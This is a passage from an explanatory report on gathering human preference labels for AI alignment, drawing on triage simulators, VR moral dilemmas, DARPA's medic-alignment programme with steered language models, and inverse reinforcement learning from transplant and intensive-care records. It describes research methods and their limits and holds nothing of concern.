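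Comparing answers to equivalent wordings helps a developer find out which conclusions are safe to use. With Bigman and Gray's second wording, a large majority still favored ignoring gender, but there was no large majority for ignoring whether someone had broken the law. A policy could reasonably rely on the answer about gender, but the answer about lawbreaking needs more work before anyone trains on it. The comparison works best when the wordings describe the same policy with different emphasis. "Immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" don't describe the same policy, so a difference between those answers isn't a sign that people are inconsistent.

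Letting people abstain can show how the task has affected them. In the van experiment, the control group answered "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, the group trained in regret for 9, and the group trained in partial return for 3. Training made people more decisive, which is useful if it cleared up confusion but misleading if it taught them to settle hard cases by arithmetic.

The researchers discarded these answers, although the standard training formula can count a tie as half a vote for each option. Half-votes suit a person who considers two patients equal, but not one who lacks the information to decide. Someone who thinks age should never affect who gets a kidney needs a third answer, and Bigman and Gray's randomised comparison supports including this one most strongly. If enough people choose it, the developer should remove age from the scores rather than give it a small weight. A policy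 that counts expected years of life will still favour younger patients, so the survey must also ask whether people object to that.

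## Simulators and virtual reality

A medic who answers a written triage case gets every fact at once, makes a choice and never sees the outcome. In a simulator, the medic has to find and diagnose the casualties, and treat one while others may be getting worse. Researchers can then record the medic's actions instead of relying on stated choices.

### What acting adds to answering

*Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* (Kman, Way and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 282 ambulance staff and medical trainees in a virtual subway station after a bombing. Participants wore a headset, examined eleven injured people, treated them with supplies from a medical bag and tagged each one by urgency. The scene took 7.8 minutes on average, and the software logged every action and when it happened. Virtual patients can also respond to treatment, unlike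 those in most live drills and tabletop exercises.

In this test, 87% of the ambulance staff stopped all the life-threatening bleeding, compared with 50% of the trainees. This difference is good evidence that the simulator measures triage skill. It wasn't built to measure preferences, because a panel of emergency physicians had agreed on the right tag for each patient and an ideal order of treatment. A medic who departed from that order on principle would have been marked wrong.

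A developer who wants preference labels from such a scene has to infer them from what people do. If a medic treats A before B, she may believe that A should come first, but A may also have been nearer, or she may not have found B yet. Kman and colleagues allowed for distance when they scored the order of treatment. A developer would also need to log which patients the medic had seen, and place patients at random so that a habit of treating the nearest one averages out.

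Simulators yield few labels for the time they take. Each of these sessions lasted about 30 minutes and produced one order of treatment for eleven patients. In the same time, a survey participant could probably compare dozens of pairs that differ in exactly the features the researcher chose. Simulators also lack real stakes. They can raise a medic's heart rate, but the medic knows that a bad choice will not kill anyone.

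### Physical and psychological fidelity

A simulator that resembles the real setting may still lack psychological fidelity, meaning that it doesn't put the person under the same pressures and make them think about the same things.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a medic will leave a bleeding soldier to look for other casualties. They could use a lone manikin with warm skin and pumping blood in a quiet room, or a laptop game with crude figures, in which the soldier's pulse drops whenever the medic walks away and voices call from behind a wall. Although the manikin is better for testing how well the medic packs a wound, the game is better for studying this choice, because only the game makes her give something up whether she stays or leaves.

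Driving researchers have long held that a simulator is valid only for a particular research question, and that a less exact simulator may sometimes produce more realistic behaviour.

Realistic pressure can also hide people's preferences. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including an experiment in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Many of them failed to avoid five pedestrians even when the alternative path was empty. Presumably none of them preferred that outcome, but they had too little time to look around. A car trained on their behaviour would reproduce the limits of human reactions.

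### The same dilemma in text and in virtual reality

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 40 people to read this dilemma or face it through a virtual reality headset. Of the 20 who read it, 20% called pushing the man morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it. Of the 20 in virtual reality, 70% pushed him.

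The two versions differed in more than the medium. People in the headset group had just practised pushing a virtual object with a joystick. During the dilemma, a voice told them that they could save the five by pushing the man, and that the choice was theirs but they should act now if they were going to do it. The readers had no practice and heard no voice, and their dilemma was mixed with nine others. Some of the 70% may have been following a cue. Both groups had ten seconds to respond, so the time limit can't explain the gap.

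Other experiments found smaller differences. The table shows selected results from Pucci and Gagliardi's review, giving the share of people who chose to sacrifice one person to save several. In the trolley dilemma, people do this by diverting the trolley rather than pushing someone.

| Dilemma | Participants | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 40 (first study by Francis and colleagues) | 20% | 70% |
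| Footbridge | 62 (second study by Francis and colleagues) | 10% | 63% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 41% | 54% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 31% | 43% |
| Trolley | 40, all of whom faced both versions | 76% | 95% |
| Trolley | 60 | 77% | 82% |

All six differences go in the same direction, but they range from 5 to 53 percentage points, so a developer can't correct written answers by adding a fixed amount. But in two studies of driving dilemmas, with 178 participants in total, it made very little difference whether people read the case or saw it in three dimensions.

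People also seem to reason differently in virtual reality than on paper. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, a 2021 study of 107 people, participants explaining their decisions referred more often to abstract principles and to consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law, after the paper version. *Learning to Triage* (Kopahs and Schumann, 2025) compared ways of teaching ethics to emergency medicine trainees. Virtual reality was particularly good for intuitive decisions under time pressure, while written cases supported analytical thinking.

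Whether answers given in virtual reality make better labels therefore depends on what the labels are for. A developer who wants to predict what medics will do under fire needs data on how they behave under pressure. A hospital writing rules for an AI in advance may prefer the judgements people reach when they have time to think about principles.

### Absolute and relative validity

Researchers who validate driving simulators compare simulator measurements, such as speed and lane position, with the same measurements on the road. A simulator has absolute validity if the numbers match. It has relative validity if the numbers differ but change in the same direction and by a similar amount. For example, if drivers slow from 90 to 70 km/h when they enter a real tunnel and from 80 to 60 km/h in a simulated one, the simulator has relative but not absolute validity for speed.

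Across 44 studies that directly compared simulated with on-road driving, about half the simulators achieved absolute or relative validity, and about a third achieved neither. The same simulator can do well on one measure and less well on another. In a virtual copy of a real tunnel, truck drivers kept the same lane position as on the road but drove more slowly. Car drivers matched their real speeds, but their lane position showed only relative validity.

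The distinction between absolute and relative validity is useful for preference labels too. An engineer who copies following distances from a simulator into a car needs absolute validity. A Bradley–Terry model can tolerate some distortion because it uses only the gap between scores. To tell medics apart, researchers need only relative validity, meaning that a medic who cares more than her colleagues about some factor on paper should also care more about it in action.

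Most trolley and footbridge experiments can't show whether a person's written answers predict what they will do in virtual reality, because they gave the written and virtual versions to different people. If virtual reality makes everyone somewhat more willing to push, the people most willing on paper will still be the most willing in the simulator. If it changes some people greatly and others not at all, written answers would be a poor guide to who will push. To find out which is true, researchers need to test the same people in both versions.

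### Scoring medics from written answers

DARPA's triage programme, In the Moment, measures the same people twice. It investigates whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an AI that decides as they would. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, one of the programme's goals is to reproduce real-world pressures in virtual reality to raise the fidelity of its assessments.

The programme describes each medic by a few attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four:

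- Merit focus: how far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus: how far the medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety: how much weight the medic gives to their own safety when there is danger.
- Search or stay: how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

Medics answer written probes, each posing a hard choice meant to bring out one attribute. In a case from the programme's early research, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief has the worse injuries. Treating the other person first indicates a high merit focus.

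*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains how the programme scored two earlier attributes, the priorities a medic gives to saving the most lives and to survivors' quality of life. Experts scored each possible answer. The team then kept the whole distribution of each medic's scores, because an average would not distinguish a medic who alternates between 0 and 1 from one who always picks a middle option. To estimate the distribution, the team used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over each score and adds the curves together.

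To compute alignment, the team compared the medic's distribution $P$ with the AI's distribution $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$M$ is the average of the two distributions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far each is from $M$. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a medic takes the high-merit option in 80% of probes, the divergence is about 0.07 for an AI that takes it in 50% and about 0.40 for an AI that takes it in 10%.

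The medic and the AI can have the same distribution of choices and still make different decisions. If each takes the high-merit option in eight probes out of ten, the divergence is 0. But if their two exceptions are in different probes, they disagree in four of the ten probes.

The other difficulty is the small number of answers. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per medic in each scenario, but they used far fewer. Kernel density estimation turns a handful of answers into a smooth curve, but its shape then depends heavily on the width the analyst chooses for the bell curve placed over each answer.

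The team later replaced the experts' scores with a calibration method. A larger group answers simple trade-off questions, which measure the attribute, and realistic cases, which show how often people at each attribute level choose each option. If people with a high merit focus choose an option 80% of the time and people with a low one 40% of the time, a new medic's choice of that option favors a high merit focus over a low one by two to one. This bases the scores on people's choices rather than an expert's opinion of each answer, though it still relies on the simple questions to measure the attribute properly.

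### Steering a language model to match

The simplest way to make a language model decide like a particular medic is to describe the medic's priorities in the prompt. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tried this on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. They asked each model for five answers with a prompt describing the target, such as high fairness, and five with a prompt describing its opposite. Each answer to the first prompt added a vote for the chosen option, and each answer to the second subtracted one. The best model, a version of Llama 2, matched the target about 50% of the time with no target in the prompt, 78% with the prompt alone and 85% with the voting.

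The researchers wrote the scenarios, decided which option counted as fair or risk-averse, and deliberately made the link obvious. The 85% therefore shows that the model could apply their definitions, not that it chose as any real medic would.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) show the effect in *ALIGN*, using the case of the thief. Without steering, a small language model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. When prompted for high "moral desert", an attribute close to merit focus, the same model treated the other person first and cited that person's greater moral merit.

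A later method takes the final choice away from the model. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have the model score every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, after showing it five similar cases with known scores. A simple formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_k (s_k - t_k)^2}$$

Here $s_k$ is an option's score on attribute $k$ and $t_k$ is the target. Suppose a medic's target is 0.8 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation. Treating a guard from the medic's own unit scores 0.9 for merit and 0.6 for affiliation, and treating a passer-by scores 0.5 and 0.1. The distance from the target is 0.41 for the guard and 0.32 for the passer-by, so the AI treats the passer-by, although the guard is the closer match on merit.

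Adams and colleagues argue that using the model to score the options and a formula to choose between them reduces bias, though the scores themselves can still be biased. The formula also turns a tendency into a fixed rule, as does a policy of always choosing the highest-scoring option. For example, if the target for merit is 0.6 and the options score 0.9 and 0.1, the first is chosen every time because it is closer to the target.

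This approach uses the medics' answers only to set the target, not to train a reward model, so a developer can switch from one medic to another without retraining anything. This is an advantage when each medic has answered only a few probes. However, as in a choice experiment, the AI can follow only the attributes that the designers chose.

Steering also works outside triage, at least for fictional people. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 choose insurance plans for three fictional customers with different risk tolerances. An older kind of system that looks up similar past cases matched the customers about equally well.

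### Do medics trust an AI that decides as they do?

At first the programme found that alignment didn't significantly predict how much people trusted an AI's decisions. Cohn and colleagues report this result from a trial with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, who faced scenarios in text and in virtual reality. The researchers thought that about 12 probes per attribute were too few, and that participants often found the scenes too unclear to apply their own priorities.

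The researchers responded by making the scenarios "salient" instead of "immersive". They cut each one to six probes and displayed a standard injury severity score for each casualty. A medic in the field wouldn't normally have that score, so this gave up some realism to make the trade-off easier to see. In the next study, alignment predicted trust for the priority on saving lives but not for the one on quality of life. When the researchers rescored the same data with the calibration method, alignment predicted trust for both. This is weaker evidence than a new study would provide, because they developed the calibration method after the original scoring gave a disappointing result.

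McVay and colleagues later recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. After answering written probes, participants saw decisions from three AIs and rated their trust in each. One AI was set to the available profile most similar to the participant's, one was set to the least similar, and one had no steering. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

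When the same participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the unsteered one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is consistent with the weak correlation, since someone with only a slight preference can still pick the same option every time. A forced choice also doesn't let a medic refuse to delegate to either AI.

Kitware built the steered language models. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the programme's target as people preferring the aligned AI to the baseline 85% of the time. Its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, but the experiment supports only the first description.

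### From written answers to virtual reality

The programme's most important claim for preference data is that the written assessments predicted what people did in an open-ended virtual scene, where they could move around and choose whom to treat. McVay and colleagues list effects on the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, patient tagging, how close participants stayed to others or to places in the scene, and their reactions to a threat.

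They give no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how useful the predictions are. If all 64 people took part, a correlation of about 0.25 would have been statistically significant while explaining only 6% of the variation in behaviour. Four attributes and five kinds of behaviour also make 20 possible links, and about one of them would look significant by chance alone. The finding is encouraging evidence of relative validity, but a developer can't tell from it how often a medic with a high merit score on paper would treat the rescuer before the thief.

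In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials with military medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The trials covered merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life saved. Researchers measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed decisions by an AI that was either aligned or misaligned with them and said whether they would delegate to it. Dstl's account of the trials, published in March 2026, gave no results.

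The British participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had reviewed was an AI, and Cohn and colleagues also concealed who had made the decisions. This kept attitudes to machines from affecting the ratings, but the studies therefore measured willingness to delegate to an unidentified decision-maker, which may differ from willingness to delegate to a program.

### Trust is not correctness

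Trust and delegation don't show that a decision was right. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot for the same programme with 263 civilians who had no medical or triage training. The participants had little basis for knowing which casualty needed treatment first, yet the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same choice as the participant.

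A medic's agreement is worth more than a lay person's, but it has the same weakness. An AI matched to a medic with a strong affiliation focus will favour that medic's unit, and the medic may trust it for that reason. Cohn and colleagues warn that a profile that strongly prioritises quality of life could lead an AI to give less care to patients with severe disabilities. They recommend that personal profiles work within official medical guidance and never override it. This is sensible, but the profile would then decide only cases the guidance doesn't cover.

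### Learning a reward from simulated flights

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) had earlier trained a reward model on preferences about simulator recordings in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to capture how experts judge the handling of fast jets. Experts often recognise good flying without being able to say what makes it good, so the researchers planned to show them pairs of simulated flights and ask which was better. The experts would judge the flights without flying themselves, which avoids confusing preference with skill.

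The algorithm uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate a total score for each flight. It then divides that score among the moments of the flight and builds a tree of if-then rules to predict each moment's reward from features such as distance, altitude and roll. An AI pilot trains on those rewards and produces new flights to compare, and the cycle repeats.

Because pilots' time would have been expensive, the reported experiments used a computer program in their place, which chose between the flights according to a hidden formula. For chasing another aircraft, the formula penalised every unit of deviation from a distance of 20 and subtracted 100 points for each step below a safe altitude. The tree performed about as well as a neural network in three tasks: following, chasing and landing.

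This is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a known rule, but weak evidence about pilots. In the main experiments, the program never made a mistake, and it judged flights by adding up rewards, as the algorithm assumed. Bewley and colleagues also tested noisy and short-sighted versions of the program, which are closer to human judges but still start from a single fixed formula. Two pilots might disagree about how much smoothness to give up for a faster response. The tree would make such disagreements easier to find, since a pilot can read its rules and object to one.

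## Learning from records of real decisions

Hospitals, transplant networks, cars and trading apps already log decisions with real stakes. A surgeon who turns down a kidney may leave a patient on dialysis for months, whereas a medic in a virtual-reality simulation knows that nobody will die. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue for using such data, giving the example of an investing assistant that learns from a user's trading history. The recorded choices are of the same kind as those the assistant will make, they don't depend on the user's memory, and the log may show what else the user could have bought that day. Logs can also be very large. In *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, Husain, King and colleagues (2019) counted about 9.1 million refusals of donated kidneys on behalf of US patients between 2008 and 2015.

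A log shows what people did, and the developer has to work out what they wanted.

### Copying choices or inferring a reward

The simplest approach is imitation. A developer trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation, and the policy then takes the action the model predicts. The policy copies people's habits and mistakes along with their judgement.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded actions, and then trains a policy to earn that reward. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, developers often prefer this when a system must outperform people, work in new surroundings or be open to inspection. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build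 on a common version:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(x,a')}}, \qquad Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(x')\right]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a person in situation $x$ takes action $a$. $Q(x,a)$ is the immediate reward $r$ plus the expected value $V$ of the next situation $x'$, discounted by $\gamma$. Training adjusts the reward until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. With two options and no later consequences, the formula for $\pi$ is the Bradley–Terry formula.

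Later consequences matter in decisions about organ offers, because a surgeon may refuse a usable kidney hoping for a better one next month. They also matter in driving. In 2021, Huang, Wu and Lv applied inverse reinforcement learning to records of ordinary driving.

### A kidney refused for want of a theatre

Suppose a surgeon accepts 90% of kidneys when an operating theatre is free and none when every theatre is in use, whatever the donor's age. Other hospitals tend to turn down kidneys from older donors before she is offered them, so those kidneys reach her later in the day, when scheduled operations fill the theatres. The log records the donor's age and the surgeon's decision, but not whether a theatre was free.

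| Donor's age | Offers | Theatre free (not in the log) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| 65 | 100 | 40 | 36 |

If the developer treats each offer as a single choice and gives declining a score of 0, the fitted scores for accepting are

$$\ln\frac{0.72}{0.28} \approx 0.94 \quad \text{(age 40)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.36}{0.64} \approx -0.58 \quad \text{(age 65)}$$

The score falls by 1.52 over 25 years, so each extra year of donor age gets a weight of about −0.06. A policy that takes the higher-scoring option would refuse every kidney from a 65-year-old donor, even when an operating theatre is free. If the log recorded when a theatre was free, the developer could compare only those offers. The surgeon accepted 90% of them in both age groups (72 of 80 and 36 of 40), so age would get no weight.

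The error arises because theatres were full more often when the donor was older. If they had been full equally often for both ages, both acceptance rates would have fallen by the same amount and the weight on age would still have been zero.

Transplant logs usually give a reason for each refusal, which should make them easier to learn from. In the data that Husain and colleagues analysed, centres attributed 92.6% of refusals to the quality of the organ or donor and 0.5% to logistics. But the reasons can be vague. *24-Month Post-Implementation Monitoring Report* (Zehner, 2024) found that US centres had explained 67.2% of kidney refusals with one code, "donor age or quality". The national transplant network, OPTN, then introduced a more detailed list, described in *Update to Refusal Codes* (2021), with a separate code for an unavailable transplant team or facility. Over the next two years,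 centres gave donor age as the reason for 4.7% of kidney refusals and an unavailable team or facility for 0.07%.

The 0.07% doesn't prove that full theatres are rare, because a surgeon who has no theatre until the morning could truthfully give a different reason, that the kidney had spent or would spend too long in cold storage. That was the most common new reason, at 21.4%. *Analysis of outcomes and reasons for refusing organs* describes a similar problem in Brazil, where 59% of the organs offered nationally were refused for "donor conditions" and the researchers couldn't find a more specific reason.

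The day of the week provides an indirect check, since donors who die on a Friday are probably about as suitable as those who die on a Monday. In a study of US kidneys, *The weekend effect alters the procurement and discard rates*, Mohan, Foley and colleagues (2016) found that the odds of a kidney going unused were 16% higher if surgeons recovered it at a weekend, according to the summary in *The weekend effect in liver transplantation*. *Is there a "weekend effect" in kidney transplantation?* found no significant difference in refusals, with 73% of offers declined at weekends and 67% on weekdays, but it covered only 311 offers, too few to rule out an effect as large as the one in the US data.

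### Facts that only the clinician saw

A log can also omit what a clinician saw in the patient. In an example from Benac and colleagues, doctors give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong.

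Their method assumes instead that the clinicians were nearly always right, and estimates how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. It first fits a single reward to all the patients, then holds that reward fixed and finds, for each patient, the smallest adjustments that would make the recorded treatments look best. In simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers knew what they had hidden, one yes-or-no fact required adjustments of about 1.2 and two independent ones required 2.7.

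The researchers also used MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Every hour, clinicians treating low blood pressure could give fluids, give a drug that raises blood pressure, do both, or do neither.

| What the algorithm could see | Treatments matched by the shared reward | Size of adjustments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 13.7 |
| Time and measurements that predict little | 55% | 13.6 |
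| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63% | 5.6 |

The adjustments raised the match to about 90% in each case. But the method fits each patient's adjustments to the treatments that patient received, so this doesn't mean it could predict 90% of treatments for new patients. The 63% match is more informative because it shows that one shared reward left more than a third of the treatments unexplained, even with every recorded measurement.

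Large adjustments can warn a developer that the records are missing information, but a clinician's mistakes can also make the adjustments large. The missing facts can't be recovered from the size of the adjustments, so the developer has to collect better records or use the existing ones cautiously. The same applies to a driving log if the driver slowed down for a child on the pavement and the sensors didn't detect the child.

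### Options that were never open

The formula compares each action with the alternatives, so if a developer includes options the person never had, the fitted model will treat them as rejected. Transplant logs contain many apparent refusals of this kind. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) explains that US transplant programmes can set filters that decline offers automatically. A centre can also refuse a kidney for several patients at once. In both cases one judgement produces many entries, and if an algorithm counts them as separate choices, its estimates will be far too confident.

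Some refusals also lack the real stakes that make field data attractive. *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys* counts refusals on behalf of patients who ranked below the person who received the kidney. The study reasonably treats these as signs that a centre wasn't interested in the donor, but the centre had no chance of getting the kidney for those patients.

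Records can also make acceptances look like refusals. *Adjusted Donor Age* followed 389 consecutive kidney offers. Surgeons transplanted 110 of the kidneys and declined 175. They accepted the other 104 at first but couldn't transplant them, for reasons outside their control. In a log that recorded only whether a transplant took place, 104 of the 279 apparent refusals (37%) would be acceptances.

The inferred preference can even reverse depending on which stage of a decision a developer uses as the label. Lung transplant centres give a provisional answer to an offer of lungs, then a final one. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (2024) found that patients with a higher allocation score, who are more urgent and more likely to survive, were less likely to get a provisional yes but more likely to get a final one. The study attributes the provisional answers to whether an operation was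 possible at all, but a developer who trained on those answers might conclude that surgeons prefer less urgent patients. Centres also seemed to treat a patient's low place in the queue as a sign that other centres had found something wrong with the lungs, so later refusals may partly reflect the first one.

Records of decisions don't always show whose preference a choice reflects. Husain and colleagues point out that US centres can decline a kidney without telling the patient. In Zehner's data, the patient's own refusal accounted for 0.11% of refused kidney offers, so these logs almost entirely reflect what centres want. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* reports that 11 US centres gave 68% of locally donated kidneys to someone other than their top-ranked candidate. The surgeons may have disagreed with the ranking, or the top candidate may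 have been ill, away or a poor match.

People also overlook options that were open to them. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an investing assistant may overestimate how many alternatives its user compared. If she looked at three stocks and bought one, her purchase is evidence only about those three. Developers can reduce this problem by logging which options appeared on the screen and excluding any the user didn't review.

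### The outcome of the other option

A log contains the outcome of at most one option for each decision, which makes it hard for developers to learn only from decisions that turned out well. If a surgeon declines a kidney for her patient, nobody learns how well it would have worked.

Marlais, Pankhurst and colleagues (2018), in *Renal allograft survival rates in kidneys initially declined for paediatric transplantation*, followed 615 kidneys from UK donors whose kidneys doctors had declined for children between 2009 and 2014. Surgeons eventually transplanted 82% of them. After three years, 94% of those given to adults who needed only a kidney were still working, compared with 82% of the 46 given to other children. The children who later received a transplant had waited a median of 198 days after the first refusal, and one of the 204 children in the study died waiting.

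This is good evidence that many of the kidneys were usable, but not that the refusals were wrong. A kidney that suits an adult may not suit a child. With only 46 transplants, the true three-year figure for children could be anywhere from 67% to 91%. Children who receive a kidney that others have declined may also be harder to treat. Nobody knows how the 112 kidneys never transplanted would have performed.

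One response is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar patients. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022), a study of decisions about liver offers, included one such method as a comparison. The method first estimates what would happen under each option and then infers the reward. The estimates can be biased if the records omit something that influenced the doctors' decisions. For example, if doctors declined livers for patients who looked frail, and the log omits frailty, the patients who received livers were healthier to begin with, so accepting an offer will look better than it is.

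### Rules, habits and payment

In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) used US liver transplant records from 1995 to 2020 to infer how decision-makers chose recipients. They assumed that, for each donated liver, a decision-maker picked a patient from the waiting list using a weighted sum of eight features, including age and blood-test results. They let the weights change gradually, as would happen if the decision-maker were learning.

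The weights on two blood tests, creatinine and INR, rose during the 2000s, fell towards the end of the decade and rose again after 2015. These changes fit the history of allocation policy, although the algorithm had no information about it. In 2002 the network introduced MELD, a severity score that relies heavily on those two tests. More and more patients then received exceptions to it, until exceptions were capped in 2015. Hüyük and colleagues also tested the method on simulated decision-makers whose changing weights they knew, and it recovered those weights more accurately than existing methods did.

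The match with history is decent evidence that the method detects changes in practice. But a change in the rules could have produced the same weights without surgeons changing their minds about how much blood clotting matters. No one really chose from the whole waiting list either, since the rules rank the patients and offers follow that ranking. A developer who treated these weights as values would be training a new policy to reproduce the old allocation rules.

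Local custom can have a similar effect. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites a study in which US heart centres' acceptance rates for top-ranked patients ranged from 12.3% to 61.5% after adjustment for donor, patient and location. Patients' needs are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

Payment and fear of liability also influence choices. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a primary care clinician who overrides an AI's recommendation of a heart-failure drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If insurers pay for each service, the referral brings in money and reduces the clinician's perceived liability. Another clinician may refer the patient because he has never prescribed the drug on his own. Neither referral necessarily means that the clinician thinks the drug is wrong for this patient.

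Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause: private knowledge of the patient, genuine disagreement, lack of time or staff, an institutional protocol, and lack of skill or confidence. Only genuine disagreement directly changes their reward model:

$$P(a' \succ r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\kappa)\left[R(s,a',c)-R(s,r,c)\right]}}, \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

Here $r$ is the AI's recommendation, $a'$ is what the clinician did instead, $s$ is the patient's condition, $c$ is the payment contract and $\kappa$ is the clinician's skill in that area, from 0 to 1. If 35 of 50 clinicians reject the recommended drug because they lack confidence, an ordinary model would learn to stop recommending it. This model gives more weight to the skilled clinicians who accepted it.

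That works only if the algorithm can identify the skilled clinicians. Clinicians don't label their overrides by cause, so the algorithm has to infer the causes from patterns in the data, and it could mistake principled dissent for lack of skill. Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, the company that developed the framework while using clinical AI with patients, and they haven't yet published a validation. The five causes are still a useful checklist, since anyone who trains on overrides has to decide how to handle each one.

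### Rare cases

Logs contain few of the emergencies where training data would be most useful. If a situation arises once in 100,000 decisions, a log of a million decisions has about ten examples. If people chose A in seven of the ten, the true share of such situations in which people choose A could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

Researchers also often remove unusual cases. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, grouped intensive-care patients by their measurements and dropped extreme values and groups with fewer than ten members, because their algorithm otherwise tended to focus on implausible conditions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* excludes kidney offers made in the pandemic years 2020 to 2022 from its main analysis. Both exclusions are sensible for describing ordinary practice, but a policy trained on the remaining records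 has to extrapolate when a patient or a year is very unusual.

### Telling mistakes from preferences

Bovenzi and colleagues mainly wanted to remove bad decisions from the data. They used MIMIC-IV records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They first inferred a reward from all the treatments, then scored each patient's care by how far its expected reward fell short of the best available. They discarded the worst-scoring half and inferred the reward again from the rest. The trends were similar when they kept 20% or 80% of the patients.

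For low blood pressure, the treatment policies learned from the remaining records achieved higher reward across patient groups. For sepsis, the gains were larger for Black patients than for white patients, which could mean that Black patients had received worse care. However, each time the researchers repeated the analysis, the inferred sepsis rewards changed a lot between the first fit and the second. The method also judged treatments by consensus, so a treatment could count as bad because few doctors chose it in that situation.

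In the blood-pressure example, the decisions to give a quarter of patients Treatment A would look like mistakes. A policy trained without those decisions would give everyone Treatment B, including the patients it doesn't suit.

Benac and colleagues also used the same database to study low blood pressure, and two researchers worked on both studies. Yet one method interprets an unusual treatment as a probable error, while the other interprets it as a sign of missing information, and the records can't show which interpretation is right.

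Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and for any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour. Suppose a surgeon always declines kidneys from donors over 65. She may want younger kidneys and choose well, want older kidneys and always act against that preference, or want nothing in particular and decline out of habit. All three accounts predict the same decision in every future case, so no amount of data can separate them.

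Choosing the simplest explanation favours the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A realistic account, with particular values and particular human biases, takes a longer program than the account based on habit, which needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The perverse account needs only a sensible account with the signs of the planner and the reward reversed. Program length depends on the programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann make a good case, which they call semi-formal, that their argument holds for any reasonable language.

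An observer therefore has to make assumptions about people that can't be inferred from their behaviour alone. Few developers would doubt that surgeons try to avoid picking the worst kidney. Choosing an assumption is harder when every explanation is reasonable. The surgeon may decline older kidneys because her patients would rather wait for a better one, or because she overestimates how often older kidneys fail. A policy should follow her decisions in the first case and correct her error in the second. The standard formula allows only for random errors, so developers who use it will mistake a consistent error for a preference.

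### Asking soon after the decision

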